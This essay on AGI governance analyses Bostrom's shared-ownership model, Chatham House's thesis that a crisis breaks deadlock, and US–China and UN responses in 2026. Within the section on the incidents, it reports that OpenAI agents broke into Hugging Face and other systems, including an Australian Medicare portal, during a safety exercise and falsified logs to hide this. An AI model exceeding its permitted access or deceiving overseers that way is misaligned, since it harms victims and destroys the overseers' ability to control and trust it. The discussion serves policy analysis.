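None of these four arrangements would prevent a second project. The Soviet Union built its own satellite network to rival Intelsat, and China might do the same with AGI under any of them. Bostrom says an international laboratory would become a world monopoly only if every capable country also agreed to stop its own projects. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, preventing that still requires binding coordination, whoever owns the leading company.

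The case for open investment is stronger as an argument about fairness between countries. Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If the 4.2% of the world's people who live in the United States shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

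Both figures are very unequal, and the comparison assumes that income comes with influence. Each American citizen has one vote, but the richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth and could buy far more shares than anyone else. A poor country's pension fund might receive some profit but have no say in how much risk the company took. Everybody would bear the risk of extinction, including people who owned no shares.

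### How much influence shareholders would have

A company can separate profits from control by issuing several classes of shares. Bostrom gives the example of Class A shares with one vote each, Class B with ten and Class C with a thousand. People everywhere could buy Class A. The company might sell the other classes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C to its founders and other key parties. Shares with more votes would then be a reward for accepting safety rules, much as access to customers is in the certification scheme.

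Suppose the company issues 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C. The holders of Class C then have about 85% of the 11.8 billion votes with 1% of the shares. A foreign government that buys a fifth of Class A receives 18% of the profits and 1.5% of the votes, so it would have almost no power to stop a launch it considered dangerous. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but founders and the host government have reasons to resist.

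Foreign owners could also lose their rights in a crisis. In 2022 Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. China would have to expect that the United States might freeze Chinese-owned shares during a conflict over Taiwan. Bostrom replies that treaties are not always safer, because the United States has abandoned some agreements early. For example, it promised during the Second World War to share atomic research with Britain, but an American secrecy law ended that sharing in 1946.

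He therefore suggests ways to make seizure harder. The company could place data centres in several countries, which could take them over if the host broke its promises. Its American data centres could also depend on regular coded messages from abroad. If nine countries each held a key and the machines needed messages from at least four, any six could shut them down by staying silent. This would give foreign governments much more influence than their votes as shareholders. But Washington would have to let other countries switch off its most important technology, which would make the plan almost as hard to negotiate as a treaty.

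Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so the host government might have to place officials inside the company or become its partner. Closer supervision could help officials catch a dangerous system sooner, but it would also make the company look more like an American national project and give foreign investors less reason to trust its independence.

### Whether owners would race less

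In the race model, shares could reduce enmity by making a rival's victory easier to accept. Suppose China's enmity towards an American project is 0.5, with 0.1 coming from the profits it would miss and 0.4 from fear of American domination. If China owned 20% of the company, the highest limit for one country that Bostrom mentions, it would recover a fifth of the profits, and its enmity would fall by 0.02 to 0.48. With an American lead of 0.2, the level of safety the leader could maintain would rise from 40% to about 42%. If all of China's enmity had come from missed profits, the same stake would have lowered it to 0.4 and raised the leader's safety to 50%.

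The division between profit and fear is invented, but a government that treats AI as a matter of national survival is unlikely to give up its own project for dividends. Bostrom accepts that shareholding is not enough to make America's rivals abandon their efforts today, but thinks it might reduce the urgency or size of those efforts, and might tip the balance toward abandoning them if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. Fear of the technology would probably be the main motive in that situation, though a stake in the other side's success would make stepping back less painful.

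Shares might do more to discourage sabotage. A government that attacked the data centres of a company it partly owned would lose money, and so would any of its wealthy citizens who had invested in the company. But the loss would matter little to a government that expected the company's success to destroy its power.

Shared ownership may be more useful between companies. An investor who owns 5% of each of two rivals receives the same share of the profits whichever wins, and so has no financial reason to want either to cut corners to beat the other. If such investors had enough votes, they could push for a slower pace at both companies. They might also use their votes to raise prices, which competition law exists to prevent. Managers who own shares only in their own company would still want to win, and under the share classes in the example their votes could outweigh everyone else's.

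Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Several companies would still be under pressure to race. A single company could take more time over safety, and the United States could help it get ahead by restricting its competitors and letting it buy them. The race would then be mainly between that company and projects in other countries, where American competition policy does not apply. Foreign shareholders would have to decide whether a minority stake was worth more to them than a project of their own.

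## What governments agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

Market rules and shareholdings can support an agreement between the United States and China but can't replace one, and at the start of 2026 such an agreement looked unattainable. In March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argued that it would probably take a disaster to change this. It said that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing have become too serious to ignore. Four months later, AI agents from one American company broke into another's computers. Governments' actions since then are an early test of this argument, and they also bear on premise 4 of the One World claim, which says that binding coordination is attainable.

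### How a crisis could break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome the obstacles. The United States sees no reason to let an international agreement limit an industry it could regulate on its own. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Regulators also have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute 100 million pounds over two years, which they say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

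A crisis can weaken these obstacles for a while, because leaders face worse consequences for inaction and a few officials can act without the usual vetoes. Lasting rules then depend on four conditions. People have to see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone has to have the accepted authority to decide quickly. Suitable institutions have to exist already, because governments rarely build them during an emergency. The main players' interests have to align enough to sustain the reforms after attention fades.

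| Crisis | What helped or hindered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The financial crisis of 2007–08 | Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and the G20 group of large economies already existed | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold |
| WannaCry, a malicious program that locked over 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day in 2017 | Technical experts coordinated well, but no international institution had jurisdiction | Stronger national cyber authorities and little new international governance |
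| The COVID-19 pandemic | Governments went their own ways, and many faced low public trust | Largely separate national responses |

The pandemic counts against the thesis that a crisis makes governments coordinate, since it killed more than seven million people by official counts and still left governments uncoordinated. The financial crisis is a much better example, but neither the Financial Stability Board nor the committee behind Basel III can legally compel a country to adopt the rules that resulted. Each government writes the standards into its own law.

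Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and both superpowers signed it. The convention was binding between rivals, but it gave nobody the power to shut down another country's reactor. A halt to superintelligence would need more authority than governments created after any of these crises.

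Rivals have occasionally agreed on strict rules without a disaster to prompt them. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica and let each other inspect their stations there. This one example doesn't refute Wilkinson and colleagues, who say only that foresight alone is rarely enough. Military use of Antarctica was also easy to give up, since neither country expected the continent to decide the Cold War.

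### The attack on Hugging Face and the breach in Australia

VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July and falsified logs in an attempt to conceal it. Australia later announced that one of the company's agents had broken into a government portal for health data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents also got into several American government web pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

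These incidents resemble one of the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues had imagined, in which a failure reveals that people have less control over AI than they thought. But the damage was tiny compared with that of a banking collapse, and the known victims were in the United States and Australia, whereas the financial crisis hurt all the major powers at once. By the standards of the Chatham House study, the incidents were a weak stimulus, and nobody should have expected them to produce a treaty.

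They did make one danger easy to picture. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

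### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. The increase is weak evidence of the July attack's effect, because chatbots, job losses and an investment boom had also arrived since 2017.

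France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting on AI. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Altman wanted elected governments to shape the main decisions, and reminded members that countries which compete and dislike each other had cooperated before when a powerful technology appeared. Bengio spoke as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess the evidence. He came closest to the One World claim, calling the danger one that none of the members "can contain alone", according to The Korea Times.

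The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any globalist scheme to control AI. China has sounded more favourable to global rules since 2023, when it told the Council that AI should not become a "runaway horse". But its main demands are about access. In July Xi called for a fair system of global governance and warned against stretching the idea of national security, which The Business Times' *Waico* interprets as a rebuke to American policy. A government that wants a larger say in global rules and fewer limits on the chips it may buy may still not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

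The UN Security Council is the only body that can legally order almost any state to stop doing something and authorise force if it refuses. Its five permanent members, the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia, can each veto such an order. The Council could therefore restrain an AI project in Brazil or Japan, but not one in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

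### A channel for reporting AI incidents

American and Chinese officials had meanwhile been discussing AI as part of their trade negotiations, in talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

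China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout. The two governments had evidently agreed on the wording. But neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

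Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on and employ technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and would have both leaders alerted quickly if an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons.

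The July attack shows why the domestic step comes first. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and it found out on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have seen an attack from American systems that the US government could not reliably explain for about a week. A telephone line between the two governments would not have helped much during that time.

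Other governments might not believe even a prompt explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The accused government could offer evidence, such as the agents' instructions and records of their actions, but those might reveal how its best systems work or where their security is weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A channel meant to prevent misunderstandings may therefore need some of the same verification methods as a treaty.

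Chinese officials seem to have wanted more detail than they got in September. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, says that time was short in September and sets out an agenda for November. The two sides would agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. They would decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what to do about a government that failed to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. The point about failures to report is the most ambitious, since imposing consequences would go beyond sharing information.

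### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, leaving the details to officials.

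Afterwards Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The same article asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

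Even a clear and honest promise of this kind would cover only part of the danger. It might stop a computer from starting a war by mistake, but it would not restrict the training of more capable models, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could act without military approval.

The next day Trump went further, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and adds that he gave no details. In Shenzhen, though, he had again told other leaders that the United States opposed globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are a bargain between the two powers that excludes everyone else. Such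 a bargain could still greatly affect extinction risk, because those two countries have most of the leading developers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building an institution without the United States. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No member of the G7 group of rich democracies or the European Union signed. Membership later grew to 38 founding states, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

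The practical work under the agreement is mostly about spreading AI, though the text also refers to making it safe and fair. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists exchanges of experience and technology, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and help with using AI in industry and medicine. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable, non-discriminatory access to models and computing power (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

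This is closer to economic globalisation than to the One World claim. Members hope to gain a technology that richer countries might withhold, and China gains partners who use its products and perhaps its standards. But wider access would add developers who could cause an accident, and the organisation has no stated power to inspect them.

China had proposed it in 2025, so it is not a response to the crisis either. The founders signed on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

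### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, attended by more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He told reporters that the summit itself had called on states to begin discussions (allAfrica, 2026), which they can do without completing a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

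According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted shared principles and methods that each country could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, pointed to the gap in countries' ability to respond. He said high-income countries have about 500 teams for handling digital incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres wanted comparable tests, common terms and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

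Much of the summit was about fairness. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, the proposal most directly relevant to extinction risk.

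A country that can test AI is better able to protect its hospitals and banks, so the two aims are often compatible. They conflict over the most advanced AI, because if every country may build AI on its own terms, nobody can forbid one of them to build superintelligence. Mottley was presumably thinking of countries far from doing so, but the principle also applies to the countries leading in AI.

### What each arrangement can do

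The arrangements fall somewhere on a range from information sharing to world government. In the table, "both" means the United States and China.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Both? | Power to inspect, bind or punish | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Yes | It can bind and punish, but either country can veto | Supranational authority over states without a veto |
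| UN scientific panel | Experts who don't represent governments | Not as governments | None | Information sharing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Both may attend | None | Information sharing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Yes | None so far | Information sharing |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Two presidents | Yes, though only Washington mentions military operations | None | Common standards |
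| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | China only | None among its stated tasks | Information sharing and some common standards |
| Risk framework proposed at Bridgetown | UN members, if they adopt it | Not yet known | Oversight with no stated powers | Common standards |
| Paris Call | Some states and companies | Neither | None | Common standards |

Nothing that governments set up or proposed in 2026 amounts to a verified treaty. The broadest bodies work by consensus, and Wilkinson and colleagues fear this will reduce any text to what the least willing member accepts. The resolution that set up the Global Dialogue schedules its 2027 meeting for New York. States can discuss a framework there, but the Dialogue can't impose one.

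The arrangement with the fewest members may have the best chance of becoming stronger. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The crisis helped bring about both, but the hotline did not cause the test ban, which the two sides had been negotiating for years. Most of the banned tests were also easier to detect from a distance than a secret AI training run would be.

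### Did the crisis move the rivals?

The incidents of 2026 may have had the effect that Wilkinson and colleagues had predicted. The channel deals with the kind of event that had just occurred. Trump rejected control of AI in September but announced joint guardrails in November. The Chinese commentary, based on conversations with people involved on both sides, describes them as more optimistic than a few months earlier. Australia, which had suffered one of the breaches, also agreed in November to open its own AI dialogue with China (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*), though it may have had other reasons.

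Another interpretation is that the rivals accepted only measures that required no concessions. Much of the activity began before the incidents. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which resembles the later Shenzhen understanding. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue date from 2025. The incident channel and the promised guardrails are therefore the main measures that the crisis may have produced. Trump's change of tone also came amid technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace his cyber director, so the July attack may not have been the main cause.

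The rivalry continued throughout. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 24 November China extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, but a researcher at its Commerce Ministry said it still had "many options" for retaliating (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

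It helps to ask how likely each outcome would have been under each reading. These figures are invented:

| Outcome by November 2026 | If a crisis can move rivals to bind themselves | If rivalry sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No new agreement | 20% | 40% |
| Talks and unverified promises | 60% | 58% |
| Binding limits with verification | 20% | 2% |

The middle outcome happened, and it was about equally likely under either reading. Someone who started out thinking the two readings equally plausible would now put the first at about 51% (60/118). Binding limits would have raised that to 91% (20/22), and no agreement would have lowered it to 33% (20/60). People who cite the channel as proof that crises work, or that they don't, are reading too much into it.

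The incidents probably influenced what the two governments discussed, and perhaps how soon they discussed it. There is no sign yet that the incidents changed what either government would give up. The governments were able to agree on a hotline because it leaves every laboratory free to continue.

### What would confirm the thesis

The Chatham House thesis is that a crisis "could" create an opening and that progress "may" require one, and this wording makes it hard to refute. A treaty after a crisis would seem to support the thesis, but if no treaty follows, a defender can say that the crisis was too small or that governments had not prepared for it. Both explanations are reasonable for 2026, but a thesis that can always be defended this way is of limited use in guiding policy.

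Supporters of the thesis that progress needs a large crisis could make it testable by saying in advance what counts. They could require that the crisis do serious harm in both the United States and China and have a cause that experts in both countries accept, and that the response be a binding limit on AI development that outsiders can check. The deadline could be about two years, since Basel III appeared roughly that long after the worst of the financial crisis. A treaty that met these criteria would strongly confirm the thesis, while a crisis that met them but produced no such treaty by the deadline would count heavily against it. Agreement between the two countries on verified limits without any further disaster would also count against it, though its defenders might then say that the July attack had been large enough.

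Smaller clues could emerge in the next few months. The channel would become a working institution if governments defined an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Consequences for a government that failed to report one would be stronger evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could specify what the guardrails require or let them drop.

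Waiting for a larger crisis would be a dangerous policy, as Wilkinson and colleagues would agree, since they don't call crises desirable. Extinction leaves nobody to write the rules. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the AI crises big enough to move governments would kill everyone, and that after each crisis people survive, governments reach an effective agreement with probability *r*. If they fail, they wait for the next crisis. The chance that extinction comes before agreement is then

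*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*)

With *f* at 10% and *r* at 50%, this is about 18%. If governments are badly prepared and *r* is 20%, it rises to 36%. If they are well prepared and *r* is 80%, it falls to 12%, which is above the 10% chance that the first such crisis is fatal.

Preparation can therefore make a large difference even if no government will sign anything beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, agreeing on red lines in advance, giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and developing ways to shut models down. MIRI's draft treaty could be one of these treaties, though its compute limits would need updating.
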